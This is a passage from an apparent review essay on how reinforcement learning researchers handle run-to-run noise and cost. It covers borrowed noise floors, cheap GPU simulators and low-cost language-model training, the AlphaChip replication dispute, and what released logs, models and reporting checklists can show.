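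The prediction was easier than it sounds because most of the improvement had already happened. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end, so the second half added at most 3 percentage points to the pass rate. Predicting that a nearly flat curve will stay that way is a weak test of its exact shape. I t is more impressive that training remained stable for another 50,000 GPU-hours, which the researchers could not have taken for granted after their experience with other recipes.

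A successful prediction also doesn't show that a second run would give the same result, because the second half of a run starts from the weights that the first half produced. If an unlucky seed had led to an asymptote of 0.60, the first half would probably have followed a curve towards 0.60 and the second half would have continued along it. The prediction would have been just as accurate, even though the recipe would have looked worse. Predicting a run from its own beginning tests whether the curve has the right shape. Measuring how much the curve varies between seeds requires separate runs, and for that the study has the three shorter runs with smaller batches. Two more full-length runs would have taken 200,000 GPU-hours.

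The method can still help someone in the middle of an expensive run decide whether to continue, because that decision depends on how much that run can still improve. It is less useful for choosing between two recipes with similar asymptotes.

### Borrowing a noise floor

Researchers can reasonably save money by applying σ from one experiment to another if they check that the noise is similar. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how to do this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, where they tested three ways of making programming agents cheaper to use. Their experiments involve no training, so the agents' models stay the same, and the noise comes from running an agent on the same tasks again.

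They had four agents and two benchmarks, which makes eight baselines, and they ran each baseline three times to measure its noise. With three methods for every baseline, there were 24 cases to test. They ran nine of these three times and the other 15 only once. For the single runs, they borrowed the standard deviation s of the matching baseline. A change counts as robust if it is larger than

1.645 × s × √(1/1 + 1/3) ≈ 1.90s.

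The two fractions represent the one run with the new method and the three baseline runs, and 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. To reach it, a single run had to change costs by 5% to 16%, or the share of solved tasks by 1.7 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

Hu and colleagues used the nine repeated cases to check whether the methods changed the noise. In eight of them, the costs varied between 0.28 and 1.38 times as much as in the baseline. In the ninth, they varied 2.39 times as much, so Hu and colleagues used that case's own standard deviation instead. They also found that raising the borrowed noise floors by half would not overturn any single-run effect they had classified as robust.

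With three runs on each side, this check can't detect much in any single case. Even if the noise were identical, a ratio of 2.39 or more would occur about 15% of the time. The cases are more informative together. Seven of the nine cost ratios were below 1, which would be unlikely if the new methods generally made the agents' costs more variable.

The design took 66 runs, at an estimated cost of $7,500, instead of the 96 that full repetition would have needed. It saved proportionally more money than runs because most of the repeated cases used the cheapest agent.

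Hu and colleagues have a stronger basis for borrowing a noise floor than Khatri and colleagues do. They measured a separate one for every agent and benchmark, and they checked more than a third of the cases in which they might have relied on it. Khatri and colleagues used one noise floor for every variant and checked none of the variants. Assuming that a noise floor carries over is also riskier in reinforcement learning. New instructions leave a finished agent's model unchanged, but a new loss function affects every update during training and can determine whether a run stays stable or collapses.

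ScaleRL could have included a partial check. Two more runs of each of two ablations would have taken 64,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the study's computing. Three runs per variant could have revealed a very large increase in variation or an occasional collapse, but not a doubling of σ.

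## Can cheaper environments and smaller models make repeated runs affordable?

Ten training runs now cost a few dollars for some games and simulated robots, and about $50 for a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on short mathematics problems. Most research groups can afford to repeat experiments at those prices. It is less clear how far results from a cheap setting apply to an expensive one.

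### Running the environment on the GPU

Traditionally, an ordinary processor (CPU) runs the environment and a GPU runs the neural network. At every step, the computer copies the agent's observation to the GPU, the network computes an action, and the computer copies the action back. The copying takes time, and either chip may be idle while the other runs.

A GPU can also run the environment if programmers rewrite it as operations on large arrays of numbers. The program then updates the positions of thousands of agents at once, each in a separate copy of the environment. The network reads the observations from the same GPU's memory, so they no longer have to be copied to the GPU. Many of these environments use JAX, a software library that compiles Python code for GPUs and similar chips.

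An early example was Brax, a physics simulator from Google that runs on the same chip as the learning algorithm (Freeman, Frey and colleagues, *Brax*, 2021). According to Google Research's *Speeding Up Reinforcement Learning with a New Physics Simulation Engine*, one such chip could match a large computing cluster. PureJaxRL, a collection of training programs from 2022, compiles the learning algorithm together with environments of this kind.

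In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used PureJaxRL's version of PPO to train agents on a game of exploration, crafting and combat. A run of 1 billion steps, equivalent to more than six years of continuous human play, takes about an hour on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Many copies of the game run at once, so no single copy has to be especially fast. With 4,096 copies, the most the researchers used, each has to play only about 244,000 steps, or 68 per second.

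We price such runs using the average rental rates in *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026), collected on 25 November 2026. An H100 cost $3.28 an hour and an RTX 5090, the successor to the 4090, cost $0.65. The Craftax row uses the 5090's price, and the Atari row uses the earlier estimate of four days on an older GPU.

| Experiment | Length of one run | Time | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, PPO | 1 billion steps | 1 hour | $0.65 | $6.50 |
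| *CRAX* reaching task, PPO | 500 million steps | 13 minutes | $0.71 | $7 |
| *CRAX* reaching task, SAC | 500 million steps | 41 minutes | $2.24 | $22 |
| One Atari game, standard training | 200 million frames | 4 days | $100 | $1,000 |

The two *CRAX* rows show that some algorithms benefit more than others from fast simulators. PPO alternates between collecting a large batch of experience and learning from it, which keeps the GPU busy. SAC repeatedly samples from stored experience, which fits this pattern less well, so it ran at a third of the speed. Fast simulators may therefore encourage researchers to study methods like PPO, even if other methods are better for slower environments.

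Some environments are also hard to move to a GPU. The physics software behind *CRAX* doesn't yet support every type of collision that the CPU version does. Moving to a GPU also doesn't help when a language model has to run a software project's tests or use a real website, because rewriting all that software as array operations is impractical.

### Twenty runs on each of eight tasks

*CRAX* applies this speed to simulated robots that have to earn rewards without breaking safety rules, for example by walking forward under a low ceiling. The paper compares its speed with that of Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this type, which runs on the CPU. On three shared tasks, Safety-Gymnasium was faster with a few copies of the environment but levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second. *CRAX* reached 340,000 steps per second on one task and about a million on the other two.

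To find out how many runs they needed, the researchers trained seven safety methods and ordinary PPO 20 times on each of the eight tasks, for 500 million steps per run. At 13 minutes each, the 1,280 runs would take 11 to 12 days on one H100 and cost about $900, though some tasks are slower.

Across all methods and tasks, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval (the distance from the average to either end) fell from about 90% of the average score with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. Further runs helped less, so the main results use ten, which left half-widths of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Scores on the hardest tasks stayed uncertain because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

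Confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five runs partly because of how researchers calculate them. Averaging alone would narrow an interval by only 37% between two runs and five, but the *CRAX* intervals narrowed by 76%. The usual formula for the half-width, t × s/√n, also includes a multiplier t that allows for uncertainty about the spread s. The multiplier is 12.7 with two runs, 4.3 with three, 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten. Even if s stayed the same, the half-width would fall from 9.0s to 2.5s to 1.2s, and then only to 0.7s. We would therefore expect the narrowing to slow near five runs in almost any experiment, so the slowdown isn't a good reason to stop there.

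With half-widths of 30%, two methods' scores need to differ by roughly 40% before the difference is clearly larger than the noise. On the easiest tasks, a difference of about 7% is enough. Ten runs are therefore enough to rank close competitors on some *CRAX* tasks but not others.

Cheap runs are also useful for testing settings. On a task where a robot pushes a block, the method FOCOPS beat three others, which scored between 25 and 34. After the researchers lowered one PPO setting, the limit on how much an update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1, the other three methods rose to about 81 and overtook FOCOPS.

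### Simpler games, and fewer of them

Researchers can also save money by choosing simpler tasks. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, asked whether the creators of Rainbow, an Atari algorithm, would have reached the same conclusions without a large laboratory's computers. Training on one Atari game took about five days on a P100 GPU, so five runs on each of 57 games took about 1,425 GPU-days, without any tuning.

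Rainbow adds six components to DQN. Obando-Ceron and Castro added each component to DQN separately and removed each one from Rainbow, as the original study had done. They used four small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and the five games of MinAtar. MinAtar keeps the main rules of games such as Breakout and Space Invaders but shrinks the screen to a 10-by-10 grid. The slowest control task took less than two hours on a CPU, and a MinAtar run took 12 to 14 hours on a GPU. Ten runs on each of the five MinAtar games would take about 27 GPU-days, roughly a fiftieth of the Atari total.

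The smaller tasks led to the same broad conclusion as Atari. The value of each component varied from task to task, but the full combination worked best overall. One important exception was distributional learning, which predicts the whole range of possible future rewards instead of their average. It had helped on Atari, but on the smaller tasks, adding it to DQN sometimes made the agent worse, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes made the agent better. A researcher who used only the smaller tasks would probably have recommended Rainbow, but might have left out distributional learning.

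Results on the small tasks were not always consistent with each other either. When Obando-Ceron and Castro replaced Rainbow's method of distributional learning with a newer one, the original version did better on the control tasks, but the new version did better on four of the five MinAtar games. They also acknowledge that revisiting a finding is much easier than discovering it. They already knew which six components were worth testing.

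Ten runs on the control tasks gave wide, inconclusive intervals, so the researchers increased the number to 100, which took little extra computing. On the small tasks, DQN learned better with an alternative loss function, the formula that measures its prediction errors. They then tested this on 60 Atari games with five runs each. Together with a newer optimiser, the alternative loss function beat the original combination on most games. With the old optimiser, the original loss function tended to be better, which may explain why DQN's creators chose it. Searching widely on cheap tasks and then checking the most promising result with a smaller number of expensive runs seems a good way to divide a budget.

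Researchers can also keep the full-size games but use fewer of them. The Atari-5 subset contains five games, chosen so that a formula can estimate an algorithm's median score on the full suite from its scores on those five. The 285 runs in the Rainbow estimate would be enough to run each of the five games 57 times. But the formula relies on patterns in the scores of earlier algorithms. A new algorithm that is unusually good at exploration, for instance, could do much better on the missing games than the formula predicts.

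### A language model for $4.71

Reinforcement learning on language models needs expensive GPUs partly because it uses a lot of memory. Standard training of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 113 gigabytes before the computer stores any text, while an RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes. Half of the 113 gigabytes holds the optimiser's running averages of past gradients (the directions in which to change the weights). Another quarter holds a high-precision copy of the weights, and the rest holds two lower-precision copies, one for training and one for generating answers.

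Chung and Du reduced the total to 18 gigabytes with two techniques. The first compresses the gradient. For one layer of the network, the gradient is

G = Σ gₜxₜᵀ,

where xₜ is the layer's input for token t and gₜ measures how the layer's output should change. Every row of G is a weighted sum of the inputs. Because these inputs mostly vary along a few directions, the gradient does too. The program finds 128 important directions, places them in a matrix Q, and stores the much smaller product GQ. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this kept 45% of the gradient's squared size, compared with 7% for randomly chosen directions.

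The second technique makes the high-precision copy unnecessary. In the 16-bit format that PocketRL uses, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a weight of 1 would round back to 1 after an update of 0.001. PocketRL stores the lost amount in four extra bits and adds it to the next update. After about four such updates, the weight moves to about 1.008. Training and text generation can therefore share one set of 16-bit weights.

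An autonomous AI research agent found both techniques, and Chung and Du repeated and extended its experiments. A year and a half earlier, *Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?* (2025) described training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one 16-gigabyte gaming card. PocketRL trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps on one RTX 5090 in 7.3 hours, for $4.71. The trained model averaged 43.0% on six mathematics tests. Six published models that started from the same model averaged 42.1% and cost between $54 and $1,077 each to train.

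Chung and Du trained the 7-billion-parameter model three times with each of three methods. Scores are averages over the six tests, with standard errors across training runs.

| Method | Score (%) | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient compressed along fitted directions | 43.0 ± 0.2 | $4.71 | $47 |
| Gradient compressed along random directions | 41.8 ± 0.3 | $7.93 | $79 |
| Full gradient, on two H100s | 40.1 ± 0.7 | $46.42 | $464 |

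Ten runs of every method would cost about $590. A very noisy comparison needs 98 runs per method, which would cost only about $920 for two variants of the cheapest method. The same number of runs cost at least $180,000 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model discussed earlier.

Surprisingly, compressing the gradient seems to improve the model, but more runs would be useful. The 2.9-point lead over the full gradient has a p-value of about 0.05 by our calculation, so three runs were barely enough to detect it. All three methods also used the same learning rate, which may not be the best one for the full gradient. Running new seeds would not resolve that problem, but testing a few other learning rates might.

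The $4.71 leaves out the cost of testing. Every 50 steps, Chung and Du gave the model 1,547 questions and generated nine answers to each. A full run therefore produces about 139,000 answers for testing, compared with 64,000 for training. Ten runs with this much testing would cost more than $47, though testing less often would reduce the cost.

The low price also depends on short answers. PocketRL limited each answer to 3,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-R1's limit was more than ten times higher and some programming agents use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Compressing the gradient saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model has to generate. PocketRL also trained a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, for 100 steps on four RTX 5090s for $23.53, so ten such runs would cost about $235.

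### Do the conclusions carry over?

The main objection to cheap experiments is that their findings may be reliable in the small setting but wrong elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues found that the ranking of methods could reverse with a larger computing budget. The choice of model and task can matter just as much.

Inexpensive experiments often use Qwen models trained on mathematics, as PocketRL does. Such experiments led to the claim about random rewards, and to reports that a model could improve with a single training question or by learning only from its wrong answers. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using mathematics problems and several kinds of logic puzzle. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers. "Operation" puzzles define new arithmetic operations, and SynLogic is a harder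 collection of logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Before training | Standard training | Random rewards | One question | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

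Training Qwen on a single mathematics question produced 81% of the gain from standard training. On SynLogic, the same method produced no gain, although standard training raised Qwen's score by 41 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts work mainly when a model is already good at a task, as measured by pass@k. Training may then only need to bring out an existing ability, which takes much less information than learning a new one.

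Another explanation, though not a complete one, is that Qwen had already seen the mathematics test. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama. But neither model could do this with the Operation puzzles, and the shortcuts still worked there.

The pattern has exceptions. Llama was supposedly a poor match for mathematics, yet learning only from wrong answers gave it most of the gain from standard training. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by almost 9 points. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between training runs, and random rewards can help or harm a model depending on the seed. Differences of 30 or 40 points are much larger than the usual noise.

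Repeating the Qwen mathematics experiment would have revealed none of this. Suppose researchers compare two methods in k settings (combinations of model and task), with n runs of each method in every setting. If the true gain has a standard deviation of ω between settings, the standard error of the average gain is

√(ω²/k + 2σ²/(kn)).

More runs per setting reduce only the second term. In an invented example with ω = 3 points, σ = 1 point and a budget of 20 runs per method, 20 runs in one setting give a standard error of 3.0 points, while four runs in each of five settings give 1.4. This assumes that the settings are a fair sample of those the researchers care about, which five tests of Qwen on mathematics would not be.

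Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tricks or Traps?*, attribute conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning techniques to inconsistent experimental settings, training data and starting models. Cheap runs let researchers test several of these choices in one study.

### More runs or larger experiments?

Researchers have used much of the speedup from faster simulators for longer runs and harder tasks. The standard test for the game Crafter allowed 1 million steps. Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter for the GPU, and PPO then reached 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes, so they designed a much harder game, Craftax. Craftax runs 169 times as fast as the original Crafter, but its main benchmark allows a thousand times as many steps, so simulating one run takes about six times as long. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best agent still averaged only 18% of the maximum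 reward on the single-player version.

*CRAX* also makes some tasks harder than the originals in Safety-Gymnasium, because training for more steps was practical. This keeps the benchmark useful for future methods, but comparing its scores with those from earlier papers requires retraining the older algorithms.

Even so, both projects used ten runs for their main comparisons, twice the five typical of older work. Faster simulation allowed both more runs and larger experiments.

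PocketRL shows less sign of this. Chung and Du trained models of three sizes, with three seeds for every method in their main comparison. At their prices, those runs cost about $300 in total, and ten seeds throughout would have cost about $1,000, plus the cost of testing. All three models belong to the Qwen family, so the extra $700 would probably have been better spent on a model from another family than on more seeds.

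## How can others check a result they cannot afford to repeat?

Outsiders can check a reinforcement learning result in three ways. They can rerun the original code to see whether it gives the reported numbers, make new training runs to see whether the finding holds up, or inspect what the researchers released, such as the trained model and its training logs.

Rising costs most affect rerunning the code and doing new runs with new seeds, because both require training. One rerun of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would cost $150,000 to $300,000 at the rental prices used earlier, which a rival company could pay but most university groups could not. We learn much more from new seeds than from a rerun, since a result that matches the original may still be untypical of the algorithm, but a useful number of new runs costs several times as much. Inspecting released material is usually far cheaper, though it mostly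 shows what happened in the existing runs.

A result can be hard to check even when training is cheap. Researchers have argued since 2022 about a Google method for designing computer chips, although one training run costs only a few thousand dollars.

### The dispute over Google's chip-placement method

Designing a chip involves deciding where to put its macros, large components such as blocks of memory. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained an agent to do this. The agent places macros one at a time on a grid, and a program then arranges the smaller components and calculates a "proxy cost" from wire length, layout density and wiring congestion. A lower cost gives the agent a higher reward. They reported that the method took under six hours and produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. Google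 later named the method AlphaChip.

Google published code for the method in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tested it on other chip designs and found that it did not outperform simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful ones over time (*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). In September 2023, *Nature* attached a warning to the Google paper and withdrew an accompanying commentary by Kahng. Google said it stood by the results (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023).

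#### The objections and the second study

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego group had not tested their method. They objected mainly to the lack of pre-training, in which the agent practises on other chips before starting on a new one. They compared this to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. In the *Nature* paper, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained agent produced in six.

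The San Diego group left out pre-training because Google had released its code without scripts for it and had written in the documentation that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training only means running the program on several chips, which the code always supported.

The group then ran a larger study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which covers the dispute up to November 2025 and responds to each of the main objections.

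| Objection to the first study | What the group did in the second |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Tested a model that Google had pre-trained on 20 blocks of its own chips, and did some pre-training themselves |
| 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512 | Used 256 |
| 8 GPUs instead of 16 | Kept 8, with the same batch size as in the *Nature* paper |
| Training stopped too early | Trained for up to 400 iterations, twice the number Google suggests |
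| Older 45- and 12-nanometre chip technology | Added 7-nanometre designs |

The two sides draw different conclusions about GPUs from the same follow-up paper by Google researchers. In its experiments, more GPUs led to better layouts, but eight was the largest number tested. Goldie and colleagues cite the trend, and Cheng and colleagues cite the paper's recommendation of the eight-GPU setup.

The table below gives some of the second study's proxy costs, where lower is better. Ariane is a processor with 133 macros, BlackParrot has 220 and MemPool has 324.

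| Design | Trained from scratch | Google's pre-trained model | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 12 nm | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.692 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 0.965 | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 0.940 | 0.825 | 0.683 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 1.044 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 1.280 | 1.108 | 1.175 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 1.107 | 0.943 | 0.956 |

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. It lowered placement cost by 12% to 15% on the four larger designs in the table, though by less than 2% on Ariane. Annealing still beat the pre-trained model on six of the study's nine combinations of design and technology. Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing and human experts still do better.

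#### Single runs on both sides

Each cost in the table comes from one run, a weakness the replication shares with many of the studies described earlier. Cheng and colleagues repeated training in the main comparison only when it failed to converge.

They did measure the noise on one design, the 7-nanometre Ariane. Nine training runs from scratch had an average cost of 0.949 and ten annealing runs 0.926, both with a standard deviation of 0.010. That difference is clearly significant, but it applies to training from scratch, which Goldie and colleagues reject. If the pre-trained model is equally noisy, a difference between two single runs must be at least about 0.028 to be significant. Annealing's lead on BlackParrot is several times that, so it is not in doubt unless bigger designs are much noisier. AlphaChip's lead on the 45-nanometre MemPool also exceeds 0.028. The other three gaps in the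 table are too small to interpret.

A single annealing run misleadingly made AlphaChip look better on timing. One timing measure, total delay, adds up how late signals arrive across the chip. In the main comparison on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the pre-trained model had a total delay of 105 nanoseconds and annealing had 141. That annealing run was the worst of ten, which averaged 94 nanoseconds.

Rerunning Google's code did not reliably give the same result. With the same seed, chip and machine, one training run converged and another diverged. The annealing program gives the same results every time, and a reviewer and other researchers have replicated them.

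Training costs about $33 an hour at the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues give. A run on Ariane took about 36 hours and cost about $1,200, and the longest run in the study cost about $6,200. We estimate that all the completed runs in the two main comparisons cost about $57,000. Nine more runs of the pre-trained model on Ariane would have added about $11,000, which seems worth paying in a dispute this important. Pre-training was a more serious barrier, because it took so long that the group included its own pre-trained models in the comparison only for versions of Ariane.

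#### What outsiders still cannot check

The original claim was about Google's own chips, whose designs are confidential. Goldie and colleagues say that engineers used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of Google's AI chips, and that the company would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project to defend a research paper. They also describe a blind comparison in 2020 on 20 blocks, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, and tied on the rest. Licensing terms prevent them from publishing comparisons with named products. These accounts are evidence that the method was useful to Google in 2020, but outsiders have to take them on trust.

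Goldie and colleagues, in turn, say they asked the San Diego group more than ten times for the files needed to repeat some of the first study's tests. Cheng and colleagues explain that one program in Google's preparation steps gives different output each time it runs, so they can't regenerate the processed versions they used.

*Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024 and published an addendum that September, without retracting the paper. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum and the release of the pre-trained model. Two months later, Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argued that the original paper had withheld critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. Goldie and colleagues object that Markov relied on two evaluations and did not disclose that he had co-written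 one of them. *Communications of the ACM*, which published Markov's article, asked Google for benchmark results showing AlphaChip's performance but did not receive them.

Evidence from public designs suggests that AlphaChip is not generally better than good existing tools. It may still have been better on Google's chips in 2020. Other groups could settle part of the question without any training, because anyone with the right design software can measure the wire length and timing of a finished layout. Google could publish its best layouts for a few public designs, and other groups could compare them with their own.

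### What released material can show

A layout is unusually convenient to share because its quality doesn't depend on how someone found it. Most reinforcement learning projects can share other material that lets others partially check the result.

| Released material | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | Whether the program matches the description | Whether it gives the reported results |
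| Logs of every run | Averages, spread, failures and whether training had finished | Whether the team left out any runs |
| Final model | Its scores, under any test conditions | How good the next model would be |
| Models saved during training | When abilities appeared, and how a change affects later training | Whether another run would develop in the same way |

Goldie and colleagues used logs this way to criticize the first San Diego study. The San Diego group had posted training curves for four of its six designs. For two of them, the agent was still improving when training stopped, and for the other two, the curves showed a sudden divergence. Goldie and colleagues could point this out without training anything. The logs could not show whether longer training would have changed the outcome, so the second study was needed to investigate that.

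*Open RL Benchmark* (2024) collects logs on a much larger scale, with more than 25,000 training runs from many contributors and a combined running time of over eight years. For each run, it records the settings and software versions as well as the scores. Researchers can compare a new algorithm with older ones without retraining them, and can calculate an interquartile mean or a confidence interval even if the original paper gave only an average. The comparison is valid only if the new experiment uses the same version of the environment and the same scoring rule.

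Outsiders can repeat the tests on a language model once it is released. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* compares published scores with new tests of the same models under standard conditions, averaging scores over 32 answers to each question. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3 scored 30.9% instead of the reported 46.7%, and DeepScaleR scored 38.5% instead of 43.1%. Some models did better than reported, including one of Nvidia's, which scored 85.7% on AMC 2023 instead of 79.3%. According to the paper, these differences partly reflect different scoring rules and test settings, so they don't show that anyone reported a false number.

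Such a test takes little compute. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so answering each one 32 times produces 960 answers. The 32-billion-parameter model described in *DeepSeek-R1* generated more than that in two training steps.

Outsiders can also use a released model to look for memorised test questions, as Wu and colleagues did with the beginnings of MATH-500 problems. In a similar test in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 80% of each problem and still answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, but none of those in the newer AIME 2025. Repeating the training from the same starting model, however many times, would not reveal such memorisation.

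Released models can also make new experiments cheaper. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues propose that researchers start from an existing agent instead of training each new one from scratch. They developed a way to transfer what one agent has learned to another with a different design, and tested it on Atari games, a simulated walking task and navigating high-altitude balloons. A group that could not afford the original training can then work on the same problem.

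Researchers who start from a released agent can test whether an improvement works on that agent, but all their results also depend on how lucky its training run was. Releasing agents from several independent runs would help, but the original team would have to train them first.

### Testing why an algorithm works

Jordan and colleagues suggest relying less on comparisons that need many runs. A benchmark can show that one algorithm scores higher than another, but not why. They recommend more "scientific testing", by which they mean controlled experiments designed to find out how an algorithm works. In their survey of NeurIPS 2022, 131 of the 144 papers with experiments contained benchmark comparisons, but only 51 contained scientific tests, so at least 38 contained both.

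#### An example about exploration

Their example is about exploration, the problem of getting an agent to try new things. They used a small grid of four rooms with two goals. One was 10 steps from the start and gave a reward of 5, and the other was 17 steps away and gave a reward of 10. An agent that explores too little may settle for the nearer goal.

They compared two remedies. The first adds a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has rarely tried in its current location:

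bonus = β / √η,

where η is how many times the agent has taken that action there and β sets the size of the bonus. After four tries the bonus is half as large as after one, and after 100 tries it is a tenth. The second remedy starts the agent in different places, choosing each location with a probability inversely proportional to the number of earlier visits. If the agent has visited three locations once, twice and four times, it starts in them with probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%.

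A benchmark would measure only the reward the agent collects from the usual starting point. Jordan and colleagues also measured how far the agent's behaviour was from optimal across the whole grid. They trained each version 100 times. Changing the starting location improved behaviour over a larger part of the grid than the standard algorithm did, and worked about as well as starting in a completely random location.

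None of the methods came close to the best possible behaviour in every environment. Jordan and colleagues suspect that the agents' updates were still too large late in training, which another experiment could test. They would have had no reason to look for this problem if they had only ranked final scores.

#### Does it need less computing?

The example took little computing mainly because the grid is tiny. It used 100 runs per version, many more than a typical benchmark study. A scientific test that compares two versions of an algorithm has the same noise as any other comparison, so it needs as many runs to detect an effect of the same size. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics do not necessarily become easier.

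Scientific testing can still save computation in other ways. Researchers can study one algorithm on one task instead of ranking eight algorithms on fourteen tasks. They can choose a measurement on which they expect a large effect, and they can use a simple environment if the question doesn't depend on scale. But a result from a small grid environment may not apply to a large neural network, and checking whether it does requires expensive runs again.

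Jordan and colleagues propose experimenting within a training run when researchers can afford to run an algorithm only once. The researcher pauses training, briefly tries a different exploration method, measures the effect, and then returns the agent to its earlier state. Suppose a full run takes 1,000 hours. Testing two methods for ten hours each at ten points in the run would add 200 hours, while ten full runs of each method would take 20,000.

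This is a good use of a run that a team has to make anyway. Both methods start from the same agent in each test, which removes much of the noise. However, the ten tests share one training history, so they can't show whether the effect would appear in another run. Short tests also miss slow effects, so a method that helps in the first ten hours may not help over 1,000.

#### The case for keeping benchmarks

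Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they think researchers should first learn how an algorithm works and then use a benchmark to check that the idea still works outside carefully controlled conditions. This check can use fewer runs because it supports a weaker claim. They also ask researchers to show where an algorithm fails.

A stronger argument for benchmarks is that people sometimes need to know which method is better, and an explanation can't replace a comparison. A chip designer choosing between AlphaChip and simulated annealing mainly wants to know which one gives better layouts. Benchmarks also expose wrong explanations, since a convincing account of why a method should work is of little use if the method loses to an older one.

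### What conferences and reporting protocols ask for

The large conferences mostly require researchers to disclose how they ran their experiments. NeurIPS, for example, requires a checklist with every submission. In the 2024 version, NeurIPS asks whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance, what source of variation the error bars cover, and how much computing each experiment took. It also asks whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs.

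The checklist doesn't set a minimum number of runs. Authors can answer "no" to the question about error bars if they have an acceptable reason, and the instructions include high computing costs as an example. The checklist for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where many language model papers appear, includes a question about whether the paper makes clear if a result is a maximum, an average or a single run. Authors who train a model only once can satisfy both checklists if they say so. This seems reasonable, since a fixed minimum would exclude most research on large models, but readers still have to judge how much the result might vary.

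Patterson and colleagues set out a workflow for comparing two algorithms that adds several checks to the two-stage procedure described earlier. After trying a range of hyperparameter settings, researchers check whether the best one is at the edge of the range. If so, a better setting may lie outside it, so they widen the range and search again. They also check whether they have enough runs before comparing the algorithms. Each check may lead to more training, so the total amount is hard to predict.

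For experiments too expensive to repeat, Patterson and colleagues distinguish between scientific studies and demonstrations, which show what a system can do without making strong claims about the algorithm in general. Jordan and colleagues similarly advise researchers to present benchmark results as examples of possible outcomes. Either approach would let a team publish a single large run without overstating what it proves.

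*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps* proposes a minimum standard for reinforcement learning on language models. Researchers should give the trained model and its starting model the same number of attempts at each question, because an apparent improvement may otherwise come from extra attempts. They should also report how accuracy changes with the number of attempts, how often the model declines to answer, and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. They should check for memorised questions and, if a language model judges the answers, test whether rewording the judge's instructions changes the scores.

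The standard also sets a minimum of three seeds, reported with an average and a range of uncertainty. This rule appears among those for testing and doesn't specify whether the seeds must come from separate training runs. Researchers could therefore train one model, test it three times and arguably comply. Most of the standard requires only testing. This makes it affordable, but it also means a result can meet nearly all of it and still depend on a lucky training run.

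Evidence on compliance is limited and not very encouraging. Jordan and colleagues say few researchers have adopted stricter statistical methods. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps* notes that the descriptions published with models often don't identify the exact prompts and test versions used. Of the ten recent language model papers and projects compared earlier, only three based their headline result on three training runs.

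Promises to share material can also be hard to enforce. The 2021 *Nature* paper said that its code was available on reasonable request, and Google made a version public seven months later. Goldie and colleagues consider the method fully open because they provide all the reinforcement learning code, along with compiled programs for some of the other steps. Cheng and colleagues had to work out what two of those programs did. They say that neither the code nor the data was fully available more than four years after publication.
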